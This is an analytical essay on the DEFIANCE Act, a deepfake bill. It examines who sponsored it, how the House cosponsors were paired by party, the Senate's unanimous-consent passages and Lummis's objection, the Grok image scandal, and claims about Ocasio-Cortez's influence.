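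The change to solicitation matters for people who ask for a fake and never get one. Under the 2024 texts, someone who messaged a stranger asking for a deepfake of a classmate could have been liable even if the stranger ignored the request. Because no image would have existed, it is hard to see how a court would have applied provisions about the "subject" of a forgery.

These changes partly address Lummis's complaint about broad definitions, but less clearly address her complaint about platforms. None of the three versions explicitly exempts platforms, and Durbin maintained that the bill had never covered them. The new $250,000 tier and punitive damages may even have slightly worsened the problem she described, since larger awards give people more reason to file weak lawsuits.

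Lummis's objection may not have caused the first round of changes either. Durbin's request in June already included a substitute he had worked out with Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa. It is unclear how much that version differed from the one the Senate adopted six weeks later. Lummis did not block the July text, so she had either accepted it or decided not to fight it.

The second round of changes better supports what Ocasio-Cortez told the Examiner. The House already had the July 2024 text when it let the bill lapse, so only the later changes could have addressed any concerns that arose there: the test of falsity, the requirement that a person receive the fake, and the clause on intellectual property. These changes are useful but fairly small. Because they appear in the House and Senate bills on the same day, the texts don't show whether she, Lee or the senators asked for them.

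One of the repairs created a mismatch between the bill's findings and the lawsuits it allows. The July 2024 findings stated that victims suffer profound harm when someone produces a deepfake without their consent. The 2025 findings limit this to deepfakes produced "with intent to disclose", but the bill still lets a victim sue a person who made a deepfake and never meant to show it to anyone. That kind of suit was already the most exposed to a constitutional challenge, and a defendant could now point out that Congress's findings no longer describe the harm the suit is supposed to remedy.

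### How she and Durbin divided the work

On 21 May 2025, Ocasio-Cortez introduced H.R. 3562 and Durbin introduced S. 1837, with the same provisions. Her earlier bill, H.R. 7569, had followed an existing Senate bill. The Hill reported that she "co-led" the reintroduction with Lee, Durbin and Graham, which fairly describes their public roles. Nine of H.R. 3562's eleven first-day cosponsors had also backed H.R. 7569, so she and Lee had kept most of the earlier group together.

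Durbin did the legislative work in the Senate. He worked out a substitute text with Grassley and requested the bill's passage in June 2024 and January 2026. In September 2025 he also filed an amendment to the annual defence policy bill based on the DEFIANCE Act, according to a press listing on the SVPA's page.

Ocasio-Cortez's work was more public. In September 2024, while the first Senate-passed version was waiting in the House, she hosted a discussion of deepfakes with Democratic Representative Ayanna Pressley of Massachusetts, the actor Sophia Bush and Martone (Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office, *ICYMI*, 2024). After the Senate passed S. 1837, she pressed Speaker Johnson for a vote and said that their conversations had been "positive and encouraging". She said this at an event meant to persuade him, before she began to blame the delay on her name.

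The division makes it hard to treat the Senate's approval as her achievement. She may have helped by making the issue better known and giving Durbin a powerful example, but he would probably have pursued the bill without her, since he had introduced it first, with a Republican partner, and could cite other victims. She would have been much harder to replace in the House, where she introduced both bills and remained their leading Democrat.

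### Why "AOC's bill" is only partly right

The Senate passed S. 1837, which Durbin sponsored, on 13 January 2026. Ocasio-Cortez neither sponsored nor cosponsored it. The bill she sponsors, H.R. 3562, was still with the House Judiciary Committee that day. The Independent therefore named the wrong sponsor when its headline said that "AOC's bill" had passed the Senate.

News outlets have been inconsistent about whose bill it is. Allison Mollenkamp of CQ Roll Call, a news service that covers Congress, correctly identified Sen. Dick Durbin as the sponsor. IBTimes UK published both *AOC's DEFIANCE Act Explained* (2026) and *Deepfake Lawsuit Rights Strengthened as US Senate Passes Durbin's 'DEFIANCE Act'*. In a video posted by his office, *Sen. Durbin Asks for Unanimous Consent to Pass his DEFIANCE Act*, Durbin calls it "my DEFIANCE Act".

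The label is reasonable shorthand for the proposal in the House, because she sponsors the companion bill, it has the same provisions the Senate approved, and she is the politician most readers associate with it. It becomes misleading when someone uses the Senate vote to measure what she can get through Congress. Even a successful House vote might not put her name first on the law, because Durbin's bill has fewer steps left. If the House passed his bill, hers, H.R. 3562, would lapse in committee.

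## The bipartisan coalition behind the House bill

By 4 February 2026, H.R. 3562 had 53 cosponsors, 26 Republicans and 27 Democrats. Ocasio-Cortez's office probably planned the near-even split, so the list is good evidence that she and Laurel Lee could recruit Republicans, but a poor guide to how many members would vote for the bill.

### How the list grew

PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, gives the date on which each member joined. BillTrack50 has the same 53 names, plus Ocasio-Cortez as sponsor.

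| Date | Republicans | Democrats | Total cosponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2025, introduction | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| 25 June 2025 | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| 13 January 2026, Senate passage | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| 21 January 2026 | 17 | 18 | 35 |
| 22 January 2026, press conference | 23 | 23 | 46 |
| 4 February 2026 | 26 | 27 | 53 |

Nobody signed on as a cosponsor between late June and 8 January. Eight members then joined in the six days up to the Senate vote, while the Grok scandal was in the news, and another 25 joined in the nine days after the vote. Eleven of those 25 joined on the day of the press conference.

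Ocasio-Cortez introduced the bill with six Republican and five Democratic cosponsors, and by the end of 13 January she had eleven Republicans and ten Democrats. The count was changing so quickly that Sen. Dick Durbin got the original figures wrong. He told the Senate that day that she had introduced the bill with seven Republicans and six Democrats, according to his office.

New cosponsors then joined more slowly. Only seven members signed on in the two weeks after the press conference, and the Congressional Record for 9 February lists new cosponsors for hundreds of bills but none for H.R. 3562. The total reportedly reached 65 by the autumn, which would mean that about 12 members joined in eight months, after 40 had joined in four weeks.

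### Why the pairing was probably deliberate

The 40 members who joined between 8 January and 4 February include 19 pairs of one Republican and one Democrat, listed next to each other. In 18 of the pairs both members joined on the same day, and in the other they joined a day apart. Claudia Tenney, a New York Republican, joined on the same day as Jasmine Crockett, a Texas Democrat. Lance Gooden, a Texas Republican, joined with Adelita Grijalva, an Arizona Democrat. The other two members, Dwight Evans of Pennsylvania and Sarah McBride of Delaware, are Democrats who joined on 20 January.

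Cosponsors are unlikely to have joined in bipartisan pairs by chance. On each of the nine days since the bill's introduction when exactly two members joined, one was a Republican and the other a Democrat. If each new cosponsor were equally likely to come from either party, regardless of who else joined that day, the probability of this would be (1/2)⁹, or one in 512. The true probability is probably even lower, because members tend to recruit colleagues from their own party.

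Ocasio-Cortez's office was also able to pair cosponsors by party. Under House rules the sponsor submits the names of new cosponsors, so her staff could hold a Democrat's name until a Republican had agreed to sign. Some bipartisan groups in Congress have admitted members in pairs to keep the parties balanced, a practice they call the "Noah's Ark" rule. Her 2024 bill had also kept an even split. This doesn't prove that she and Lee made a formal agreement, and the two extra Democrats suggest that any rule had exceptions, but no other obvious explanation fits the dates as well.

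If pairing means that a Democrat can join only when a Republican does, the number of Democratic cosponsors depends on how many Republicans the sponsors can find. Ocasio-Cortez could probably have signed up many more Democrats if she had wanted a long list. The Senate Judiciary Committee's June 2026 press release, *Durbin, Graham Announce First Artificial Intelligence Company Endorsement Of DEFIANCE Act*, names the Democratic Women's Caucus among the bill's endorsers, yet only 13 of the cosponsors in February were Democratic women. The 27 Democratic cosponsors are therefore a minimum for the bill's Democratic support, probably a very low one, and the count of 26 Republicans is more informative.

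### Which members signed

The cosponsors come from nearly every part of both parties. Rashida Tlaib of Michigan, one of the most left-wing Democrats in the House, and Anna Paulina Luna of Florida, a Republican and close ally of President Trump, joined on the same day. Many other cosponsors are nearer the centre, such as the Republican Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey.

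Women hold roughly one in seven Republican seats in the House but account for 11 of the bill's 26 Republican cosponsors. About half of the Democratic cosponsors are women, which is close to their share of the party's seats. One explanation is that deepfakes directly threaten female politicians of both parties, which gives Republican women a reason to sign that most of their male colleagues lack. Another is that Lee asked the women she knew best.

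Personal contacts may also explain why nine of the 26 Republican cosponsors come from Florida or New York, the home states of Lee and Ocasio-Cortez. Florida sends many Republicans to the House, so its five cosponsors are not very surprising. New York sends only seven, and four of them signed. Some of these members, such as Mike Lawler of New York, also represent competitive districts, where working with the other party can help at election time. Even so, the willingness of New York Republicans to cosponsor her bill suggests that Ocasio-Cortez has some influence across party lines, since their party often attacks her there.

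At least eight of the 53 have served on the House Judiciary Committee in this Congress: the Republicans Lee, Gooden and Jeff Van Drew, and the Democrats Jamie Raskin, Ted Lieu, Lou Correa, Jared Moskowitz and Crockett. Raskin is the committee's senior Democrat. But the committee has more than 40 members, most of them Republicans, and its chair, Jim Jordan, was not a cosponsor. The coalition was therefore far short of a majority on the committee, where H.R. 3562 was stuck.

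### The press conference of 22 January

Nine days after the Senate vote, Ocasio-Cortez, Lee and Paris Hilton drew a large crowd outside the Capitol, according to Axios' *Paris Hilton joins AOC in fight against AI porn* (2026). Mollenkamp's *Paris Hilton joins House advocates behind deepfakes bill* reported that four other cosponsors joined them: Tlaib, Luna, McBride and Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican. Tenney and Mariannette Miller-Meeks, an Iowa Republican who cosponsored the bill that day, also attended.

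The coalition was broad enough to include both Mace and McBride. McBride is the first openly transgender member of Congress. In November 2024, before McBride took office, Mace proposed barring transgender women from the women's restrooms at the Capitol and said she had McBride in mind. Members who disagree that bitterly could still support the same bill because they had to agree on very little beyond the wrong it addresses.

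Ocasio-Cortez argued on moral grounds that Congress had a duty to act because women lose their jobs over deepfakes, teenagers change schools and "children lose their lives". She presented the bill as the second half of the TAKE IT DOWN Act. According to her office, she also called her partnership with Lee, Durbin and Graham a bright spot in a time of deep division. She told the Washington Examiner that she would attend a signing ceremony at Trump's White House.

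Some of her figures were weaker than her argument. She said that one in eight teenagers knows a friend targeted with deepfakes, and then that a middle or high school student "most likely" knows a victim. If the first figure is right, most teenagers don't know a victim, and the second claim is wrong. She also said that more than 90% of AI-generated deepfake images were nonconsensual pornography. Figures like this usually come from counts of deepfake videos, such as the 2019 study cited in the Senate Judiciary Committee release, which put the share at 96%. A count of videos from 2019 is weak evidence about the images people make with today's tools.

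She was also generous about the House's failure to act in 2024. She told the Examiner that the Senate had passed the earlier bill "very close to the end of the term", just as the sponsors were making breakthroughs. The Senate passed it in July, more than five months before that Congress ended. She had a point, since few working days remained in an election year, but House leaders could have held a vote if they had wanted to.

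Lee, who later complained about the delay, said that the law had fallen behind the technology and that the bill "closes that gap". She also answered objections a Republican colleague might raise, saying that "extensive work" had dealt with any First Amendment problems and that the bill created no right to sue technology companies and did not change Section 230. She defended the ten-year limit by saying that victims may not discover the abuse right away, and said the privacy protections were meant to avoid traumatising them again, Mollenkamp reported.

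She was right about Section 230 but too confident about the First Amendment, given the doubts about suing over a deepfake that its maker never shares. Still, she was right to raise both points, because Republicans who dislike regulation or lawsuits against businesses needed to hear from a fellow Republican that the bill involved less of both than they might assume.

Lee also said she was very optimistic that the Judiciary Committee would soon take up the bill and the House would then vote on it. Ocasio-Cortez instead appealed directly to Speaker Johnson, who could bypass the committee by taking up the Senate's bill.

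### What Lee and Mace bring

Lee is the first cosponsor named on H.R. 3562 and its Republican co-lead. A co-lead has no formal powers, but other members know from the title whom to ask about the bill. Before entering Congress, Lee was a federal prosecutor, a state judge and Florida's secretary of state, so she can speak with some authority about how a lawsuit works. Unlike Ocasio-Cortez, she also sits on the committee that has the bill.

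Lee's support is useful mainly because it lets another Republican describe H.R. 3562 as Lee's bill. Claudia Tenney's office took a similar approach in its press release about the event, *Congresswoman Tenney Joins Effort to Advance the DEFIANCE Act* (2026), which calls the bill "bipartisan" and talks about victims regaining control over their likeness but doesn't mention Ocasio-Cortez.

Lee's reasons for backing the bill also differ slightly in emphasis from those of her co-lead, Ocasio-Cortez. Lee said in June 2026 that AI had created "incredible opportunities" as well as new tools for exploitation, while Ocasio-Cortez had said in January that corporations were finding new ways to profit from deepfakes.

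Mace told Garcia that she had just had a Grok-generated image of herself taken down, calling it "sexually explicit, in my opinion, and disgusting". But she blamed the person who wrote the prompt, not the technology. Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, had similarly defended it by saying that it generates images only when users ask.

This view fits the DEFIANCE Act well, since the bill is mostly aimed at individuals. But Mollenkamp cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced three million sexualised images in 11 days. Victims can't realistically sue the users behind that many images one by one, and an AI tool that refused the requests would prevent far more harm. Mace can support the bill without accepting this argument, and a Democrat who wants much stricter rules for AI companies can support it too. The coalition holds together partly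 because the bill doesn't try to settle that disagreement.

Her experience may explain her urgency, but it does not explain why she signed, because she had been a cosponsor since May 2025. Her words "in my opinion" leave open whether the image would have met the bill's definition.

### What Hilton and Mani bring

Hilton joined mainly because of the leaked video. "People called it a scandal. It wasn't. It was abuse," she said, according to The Washington Times (2026). She said there were no laws to protect her then, and not even words for what had happened. She described the later deepfakes of her as the same kind of act, a use of someone's likeness to "humiliate, silence, and strip them of their dignity". She also said she wanted to protect her young daughter.

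She brings attention that few members of Congress could attract on their own, and she has some lobbying experience, having campaigned for a 2024 law on the abuse of children in residential facilities. She also has no obvious party role, which makes it easier for a Republican to stand beside her than beside Ocasio-Cortez. Her fame can fill a press conference, but the House still had not voted when she returned to the Capitol in November.

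Francesca Mani, from New Jersey, was 17 at the time of the press conference and 14 when someone made deepfakes of her. Her school's administrators told her that nobody could be held accountable because no law covered it. She said she answered, "I will bring you a law." She wanted the bill mainly for its financial penalties, which she thought would deter people whose ethics did not.

Mani's case is closer than Hilton's to what most families worry about. It is also a harder case for the bill if a classmate made the images. Mani's argument depends on a teenager thinking about a lawsuit before opening the app. Some teenagers might, particularly after a well-publicised judgment against a peer, but that is a lot to expect of a 14-year-old.

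### Advocacy groups and technology companies

In January, Durbin's office listed 22 organisations that endorsed the DEFIANCE Act, including the National Women's Law Center, which litigates and lobbies for women's rights, the anti-pornography National Center on Sexual Exploitation, and SIECUS, which promotes comprehensive sex education. These groups would disagree about much of the sexual material that adults make willingly, but they can agree on this bill because it is based on consent. The anti-pornography campaigners have accepted a bill that exempts most commercial pornography.

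The groups want different things from the bill. Survivors' organisations want to give victims some power over the people who harmed them. Women's groups tend to treat deepfakes as a barrier to equality. In a letter asking House members to cosponsor the bill, the American Association of University Women linked deepfakes to lost jobs and lost education. Digital rights groups, which worry about censorship, want the bill to set a precedent. Fight for the Future calls it a model of what "good AI legislation *actually* looks like".

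AAUW also warned members in its letter that it may count votes on the issue in its congressional scorecard, which it publishes so that voters can compare politicians' records (AAUW, 2026). This gives members a reason to vote for the bill if it reaches the floor, but it doesn't encourage the leadership to schedule a vote. It may even discourage them from doing so, since members can't be scored on the bill without a vote.

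By June, Microsoft, Mozilla and the dating app Bumble had joined the list, and OpenAI endorsed the bill that month. Durbin and Graham presented OpenAI as the first AI company to do so, which is true only if Microsoft is not counted as one. AAUW explained this support by saying that the bill would "not burden AI companies". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that it would "hold people to account". Whether or not the endorsements are self-interested, they help politically because a Republican who worries about hurting the AI industry can now point to support from several of its largest firms.

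### How strong the coalition is

No rule stops a cosponsor from voting against a bill, though one who does may have to explain why. Members can also ask the House to remove their names while the bill is in committee. Cosponsors have no special power to force a vote, however many there are.

A bill needs 218 votes to pass the House when every seat is filled and every member votes. Ocasio-Cortez and her 65 cosponsors make 66 supporters, but one of them, Eleanor Holmes Norton, is the delegate for the District of Columbia and cannot vote on final passage. That leaves 65 likely votes, 153 short of a majority.

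The bill may have more votes than its short list of cosponsors suggests, since most members never cosponsor most of the bills they vote for, often because nobody asks them. The Fulcrum reports, for example, that only four House Republicans signed the petition to force a vote on releasing the government's files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender. When the vote came in November 2025, all but one of the Republicans who took part supported release. Trump had dropped his opposition in the meantime, which probably explains most of the change. Signing the petition also meant defying the party's leaders, a much bigger step than cosponsoring a bill. The vote shows that signature counts can badly underestimate support, but it doesn't show that the DEFIANCE Act would do as well.

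Counting the two parties separately gives a better estimate. The House has about 214 Democrats. If all of them backed the bill, it would need only four Republicans, and it had 26 Republican cosponsors by February. That makes about 240 votes, so the bill would still pass if more than 20 Democrats or Republican cosponsors defected. This assumes that Democrats are nearly united, which no vote has tested. Some might object on free-speech grounds, but no House Democrat or Republican has publicly opposed the bill.

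Johnson told Garcia in January that he was "certainly in favor of it" but added that "we've got to find the vote tally". He may have meant a count of his own party, since House Speakers usually prefer to bring up bills that most of their members support. The bill's 26 Republican cosponsors are only about one in eight House Republicans, too few to show that level of support. If he meant a majority of the whole House, the bill very probably had one already. A person working on the bill went further, saying that "everything is aligned for it to pass", according to The Daily Wire. Someone in that position has good reason to sound confident, but the likely House majority supports the claim.

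## What the Senate's unanimous consent shows

The Senate has passed the DEFIANCE Act twice, both times by unanimous consent, without counting votes. The House has never voted on it. A bill can pass by unanimous consent because every senator wants it, or because a few want it and no one else objects strongly enough to block it. The result is the same either way, so its value as evidence of support depends on how senators give their consent and what they risk by refusing.

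### How unanimous consent works

Passing a bill through the Senate without unanimous consent is slow. The majority leader moves to take it up, opponents can prolong the debate, and ending the debate generally takes 60 votes and several days. If no senator objects, the Senate can skip these steps. It can even take a bill from its committee and pass it immediately, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Measures Are Brought to the Senate Floor*.

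Most of the work happens before anyone speaks on the floor:

1. The sponsor asks the party leaders to find out whether anyone would object. Congressional Research Service's *Bypassing Senate Committees* (2017) calls the informal checks "clearance" and "hotlining".
2. Each party's staff contact their own senators' offices, usually with a deadline. An office that doesn't reply counts as having no objection.
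3. A senator who does object can say so privately, and the sponsor can then offer changes.
4. Once both parties have cleared the bill, a senator asks on the floor for consent to pass it. If nobody present objects, the presiding officer declares it passed.

A senator can also make a live request without clearing the bill first. The request will probably fail if anyone dislikes the bill, but the opponent then has to come to the floor and object in public. Sponsors sometimes make requests they expect to lose for this reason.

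One objection defeats a request for unanimous consent, but the sponsor can ask again, try to attach the text to another bill, or persuade the majority leader to give it floor time. Leaders have little floor time to spare, so a single determined objector can come close to vetoing a bill that isn't among the leaders' priorities.

The DEFIANCE Act passed the Senate by unanimous consent on 13 January 2026, so there is no list of how each senator voted. Under unanimous consent, no clerk calls the roll, and senators don't have to be in the building. The Senate held one recorded vote that day, rejecting by 52 to 47 a motion to take up a resolution against a health insurance rule, according to wtfvote.us' *What Happened in Congress on Tuesday?* (2026). Anyone can look up how each of those 99 senators voted.

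### Is unanimous passage rare?

Passage by unanimous consent is closer to the norm among measures that the Senate approves, although Garcia's article in The Independent called it rare. Over ten Congresses up to about 2010, an average of 93% of approved measures passed the Senate without a roll call. Most matters also still reach the floor through unanimous consent requests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Unanimous Consent Agreements Regulate Senate Floor Action*.

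The 93% figure probably makes unanimity look more routine than it is for a bill like this one, because it includes resolutions that never become law, many of them ceremonial, and measures passed by voice vote, where senators call out "aye" or "no" and nobody records the names. The share must be lower for bills that create a new right to sue. But another deepfake bill, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, also passed the Senate unanimously in two successive Congresses, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz-Klobuchar Bill to Protect Teenagers from Deepfake ‘Revenge Porn’*.

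Durbin also used the word "rare" after his bill passed in January 2026, but he was talking about the Senate passing legislation at all. That is a better description, because most bills never leave committee. Getting the bill to the point where the Senate would pass it was an achievement for its sponsors, but its passage without a recorded vote is much less remarkable.

Senators do refuse unanimous consent for political advantage. *Note 23. Unanimous Consent in the Senate, Part I*, from the newsletter Steve's Notes, describes the end of routine consent for presidential nominations and links it to partisan strategy. It is therefore meaningful that no senator objected to the DEFIANCE Act.

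### The objection of 12 June 2024

Durbin made his first request live, after a speech about the harm deepfakes do. He probably expected it to fail, since Cynthia Lummis was on the floor with a detailed answer ready. She named a rival bill she preferred.

Lummis objected to the burden on online services as well as the broad definitions. She said they would have to "constantly police user-generated posts", and that even those making an honest effort to remove deepfakes could face many frivolous lawsuits. She argued that this would hold back American technology. She wanted a law aimed at publishers and people who knowingly distribute the images, and said that Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, and Amy Klobuchar already had a bill that did this. Their bill later became the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

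Durbin answered that "there is no liability under this proposed law for tech platforms", according to the Congressional Record. He also read the requirement that a defendant know, or recklessly disregard, that the victim had not consented. He had the stronger argument about people who share a deepfake innocently, since the bill didn't cover them. His answer on platforms was too simple, because their main protection was Section 230, a separate law that he didn't mention.

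Six days later Lummis joined the Cruz-Klobuchar bill, Huggins reported in the Daily Dot article *Senator who blocked Democrat bill to penalize non-consensual deepfakes*. Her position is defensible, even though that bill required platforms to remove images and Durbin's did not. A company can plan for a fixed duty and hire people to carry it out, but it can't easily predict how many people will sue it or what a court will decide.

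Another possible explanation, less flattering to Lummis, is that donations influenced her objection. Huggins found in *Bill to fight non-consensual deepfakes blocked by senator* that she had received nearly $55,000 since 2022 from three leaders of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm. The firm had invested in Civitai, a site for sharing AI models that had reportedly profited from nonconsensual sexual deepfakes of real people. Lummis didn't respond to a request for comment. The donations show that she had ties to investors who might dislike lawsuits over such deepfakes, but not that the money influenced her. She was already known as a friend of the technology industry, especially cryptocurrency, which could explain both the donations and the objection. People at the firm had also given to other members of Congress.

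Chuck Schumer, a Democrat from New York and then the majority leader, became a cosponsor on the day of the objection. The next day he complained on the floor that "only one member" had blocked the bill, Axios reported. Lummis was the only senator who objected, but others may also have opposed the bill, since one objection was enough to block it.

### What had changed by July

The Senate passed the bill 41 days later, on 23 July 2024. News reports credited the amendments for its passage. Gizmodo's *Senate Unanimously Passes Anti-Deepfake Porn Bill* reported that the sponsors had added a section of findings, narrowed the definition of "digital forgery" and updated the damages.

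The definition had barely changed since January. The main narrowing was in the claim against someone who makes a deepfake but doesn't plan to share it, which now required actual or likely harm.

These changes probably did not win Lummis over. The text she blocked in June and the one that passed in July were both Durbin-Grassley substitutes, and they may have been very similar. By 11 July, 29 days after her objection, Durbin had put what appears to be the final wording into an amendment to the annual defence bill (Congressional Record, 2024), so any negotiation over the text had probably finished by then.

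The amendment may have mattered more as a tactic. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so members often try to attach stalled proposals to it. If Durbin's amendment had a realistic chance, an opponent could no longer count on stopping the proposal with one objection. But most such amendments never get a vote, so this one put at most mild pressure on opponents.

Support from industry may also have weakened the case against the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin Applauds Senate Passage Of His Bipartisan Bill* lists the Software & Information Industry Association and ACT | The App Association among the supporters. Durbin's June statement, the committee's *Senate Republican Blocks Durbin's Attempt to Tackle Nonconsensual, Sexually-Explicit Deepfakes*, named no technology trade groups, though its list ended with "and others". If the two groups began supporting the bill between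 those statements, senators would have found it harder to argue that it would hurt the groups' members. Lummis gave no reason on the floor for letting the bill through.

The Senate passed the bill quickly. Schumer made the request himself during the day's closing business, and nobody debated it, according to the Congressional Record's *Disrupt Explicit Forged Images and Non-Consensual Edits Act of 2024* (2024). He used unanimous consent to take the bill from the Judiciary Committee and adopt the substitute. The final step was technically a voice vote, according to the official bill history on GovInfo. Schumer then added, "That, by the way, just to note, is the deepfakes bill." Immediately afterwards, the Senate used consent again to pass a bill about the financing of synthetic drugs, and Schumer set the next day's schedule.

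Two days later, Schumer told the Senate that the deepfake bill deserved more attention because it had passed "late Tuesday night after most were gone", according to the Congressional Record's *Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024* (2024). Many senators therefore took no part in passing the bill beyond not stopping it. Absent senators could still have told their party leadership to object, so the timing doesn't mean that Schumer slipped the bill past them.

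Ocasio-Cortez announced on X that the bill had passed "100-0", in a post that Walcott quoted for the media company Valuetainment. But the Senate passed it by unanimous consent, without a 100-0 vote. That means no senator objected, not that all 100 declared their support. Only Durbin and six cosponsors had put their names to the bill before it passed, and two more senators signed on in the eight days afterward.

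| | 12 June 2024 | 23 July 2024 | 13 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Durbin | Schumer | Durbin |
| Senate majority | Democratic | Democratic | Republican |
| Discussion on the floor | Durbin's speech, Lummis's objection, Durbin's reply | None | Durbin's speech |
| Result | Blocked | Passed by voice vote | Passed by unanimous consent |
| Senators' votes recorded | None | None | None |

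### The Grok scandal

In late December 2025, users began replying to women's photographs on X with requests that Grok, the site's AI chatbot, undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the altered pictures publicly in the same thread. Some of the pictures were of underage girls. Nudifier apps had offered much the same service for years, but their users had to find the app and then spread the image themselves. Grok let users make and publish a fake with a single message, in a thread where the woman pictured could see it happen.

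The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok generated three million sexualised images in 11 days. Governments elsewhere reacted within days. The European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok. Indonesia blocked the chatbot on 10 January, and Malaysia followed a day later. On 12 January Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X. By then X had limited image generation on the site to paying subscribers, who could still use it to digitally undress strangers.

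The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act the next morning. Durbin had introduced the bill, S. 1837, in May 2025, seven months before the Grok scandal, and the Senate passed it unchanged. Engadget's *Senate passes Defiance Act for a second time to address Grok deepfakes* presented the vote as a response to the scandal, which may well explain its timing.

### Durbin's speech of 13 January 2026

Durbin spoke right after a Republican senator had accused Democrats of tolerating welfare fraud in Minnesota. He began with a less divisive subject, the effect of phones and social media on children, and recalled parents who had told his committee about children who had taken their own lives. He then turned to deepfakes, and cited a survey in which 85% of Republicans and Democrats supported prohibiting sexually explicit ones. He said that "we just might pass a bill", though it would be "miraculous".

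Grok was his main new example. He described users asking it to undress women and underage girls, and said that "X still has not prevented Grok from creating these exploitative images". He also cited a 900% rise in deepfake pornography videos since 2019, but this seems to be the same "ninefold" rise he had cited in June 2024, in which case it doesn't cover the 19 months in between. The Grok example was useful partly because his colleagues had been reading about it that week.

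But the bill covered his example less well than he suggested. He complained that X didn't take the images down when people pointed them out, and said that under the bill, "if they are guilty of such reckless misconduct, they can be sued for it". In June 2024 he had told Lummis that technology platforms faced no liability at all. The bill had gained no provision about platforms since then, so Section 230 would probably still block a claim that X was too slow to remove an image. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal rule addresses this but had not yet taken effect.

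The bill might not have covered many of the images. Durbin mentioned fakes that show a person in lingerie, and users often asked Grok for pictures of people in bikinis, but most images of that kind would fall outside the bill's definition.

No senator challenged Durbin on any of this, not even Lummis, who had earlier complained that the bill would make platforms liable. Senators' offices had presumably cleared the text before he spoke, and they had no reason to withdraw their consent because he described it loosely. Their silence therefore doesn't show whether they agreed with him about what the bill would do to X.

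He then asked the Senate to discharge the Judiciary Committee and take up the bill, and separately to pass it. Tim Sheehy, the Montana Republican presiding, heard no objection to either request. Graham, the bill's lead Republican, could not be there. After brief thanks from Durbin, the Senate moved on to health insurance.

### How much Grok mattered

The scandal probably explains why the bill passed in January better than why it could pass at all. wtfvote.us lists no Senate action on S. 1837 between its referral to committee on 21 May 2025 and its passage almost eight months later, within about three weeks of the scandal breaking. The timing could be a coincidence, since senators had just returned from their winter break and clearance happens out of public view. But the scandal gave Durbin a reason to ask for a decision immediately, and it made objecting more embarrassing.

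The Senate passed a very similar bill in July 2024, in a week when no scandal like Grok's was in the news. That is the best evidence that the Grok scandal wasn't necessary for the bill to pass. The first passage also made the second easier, because a senator who had let the earlier version through would have had to explain objecting to one that the sponsors had since narrowed.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act may have helped too. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Durbin hoped its enactment would give his bill more momentum, and that the first lady, Melania Trump, had lobbied for the act. Her support made legislation against deepfakes politically safe for Republicans, who now held the Senate majority. The new law also removed one of Lummis's arguments, because Congress had passed the bill she had wanted instead. An opponent could have argued that one deepfake law was enough, but nobody did so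 on the floor.

Without the Grok scandal, the bill would probably still have passed the Senate in this Congress, though it might have waited much longer for floor time. The Senate had passed it before, its text had become narrower, and no senator was openly fighting it.

### The credit Durbin gave Ocasio-Cortez

Durbin praised Ocasio-Cortez twice on 13 January, according to the Congressional Record. Before requesting unanimous consent, he called her a partner in the work and said she had "spoken out to spare others what she has been through". After the bill passed, she was the only person he thanked by name, for her leadership and bravery. This was generous, particularly as he could have thanked Graham again.

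He praised her advocacy and her courage in talking about her own experience. He did not say that she had persuaded any senator to support the bill or drop an objection.

Senators had given her less attention when they passed the bill in 2024. In a speech two days after the vote, Schumer thanked Durbin for leading the effort and didn't mention her. Durbin's press release on the passage didn't mention her either. By January 2026, Durbin's office named her as one of four members who "championed" the bill, along with Durbin, Graham and Laurel Lee, according to Capitol Releases. Her closer public association with the bill may reflect her campaigning, or Durbin's office may simply have named the members leading the bill in the House because it now wanted the House to act.

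### What silence can prove

The bill's passage in January 2026 shows that no senator was willing to block it, though a single objection from Lummis had stopped it in June 2024. Any Republican who wanted to deny Ocasio-Cortez a success could have objected, so her connection with the bill was not enough to block it in the Senate. But the unanimous consent request was for Durbin's bill, with Graham as its lead Republican, and many offices may have cleared it without thinking about her.

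Unanimous consent doesn't prove that senators were enthusiastic about the bill. The Office of Senator Heinrich's *Heinrich Advances Legislation to Combat Nonconsensual Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* names nine senators behind the current bill, including the two leading it, while the tracker Bill Sponsor lists five. Even the higher count leaves 91 who had not formally signed on. Some of them surely liked the bill, and it might well have passed a recorded vote by a wide margin. Others may have had doubts that they didn't consider worth a public fight against victims of sexual abuse.

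The bill's passage also doesn't show how much influence any one person had, because a consent request doesn't show who persuaded whom. The two requests in 2024 make it especially hard to credit Ocasio-Cortez's story with the result. In June, Durbin told the Senate about her experience at some length, and Lummis blocked the bill. In July, nobody mentioned her or argued for the bill on the floor, and it passed. She may have helped in private or by drawing attention to the issue, but showing that would require evidence other than the Senate's consent.

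## The Independent's argument that the bill showed her growing influence

In the week the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, Garcia called it "the latest sign" that Ocasio-Cortez had gained influence in a legislature that once dismissed her. Garcia's conclusion that Ocasio-Cortez is now a "power broker" is probably right in the sense that other Democrats want her help in elections. The case that she can pass laws or win posts is much weaker, and the Senate vote adds very little support for either claim.

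### The argument and its missing step

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly like this:

- Premise 1: The Senate passed Ocasio-Cortez's bill, and no senator objected.
- Premise 2: House Democratic leaders used to oppose her. In December 2024 she ran for the party's top seat on the Oversight Committee and lost to a more senior member.
- Premise 3: She has since gained a seat on a powerful committee, helped moderate Democrats raise money and found a larger audience for what she says.
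- Conclusion: She has become a power broker and one of her party's leading messengers.

To draw this conclusion from the Senate vote, Garcia must also assume that the Senate would have been less likely to pass the bill if House Democrats had thought less of its House sponsor. The article doesn't state this assumption.

The article is also unclear about where she has influence. The subheading refers to the Democratic caucus, while the text refers to the "legislative body", which includes Republicans. Most of Garcia's examples concern Democrats, so it is fairer to test the claim about her own party.

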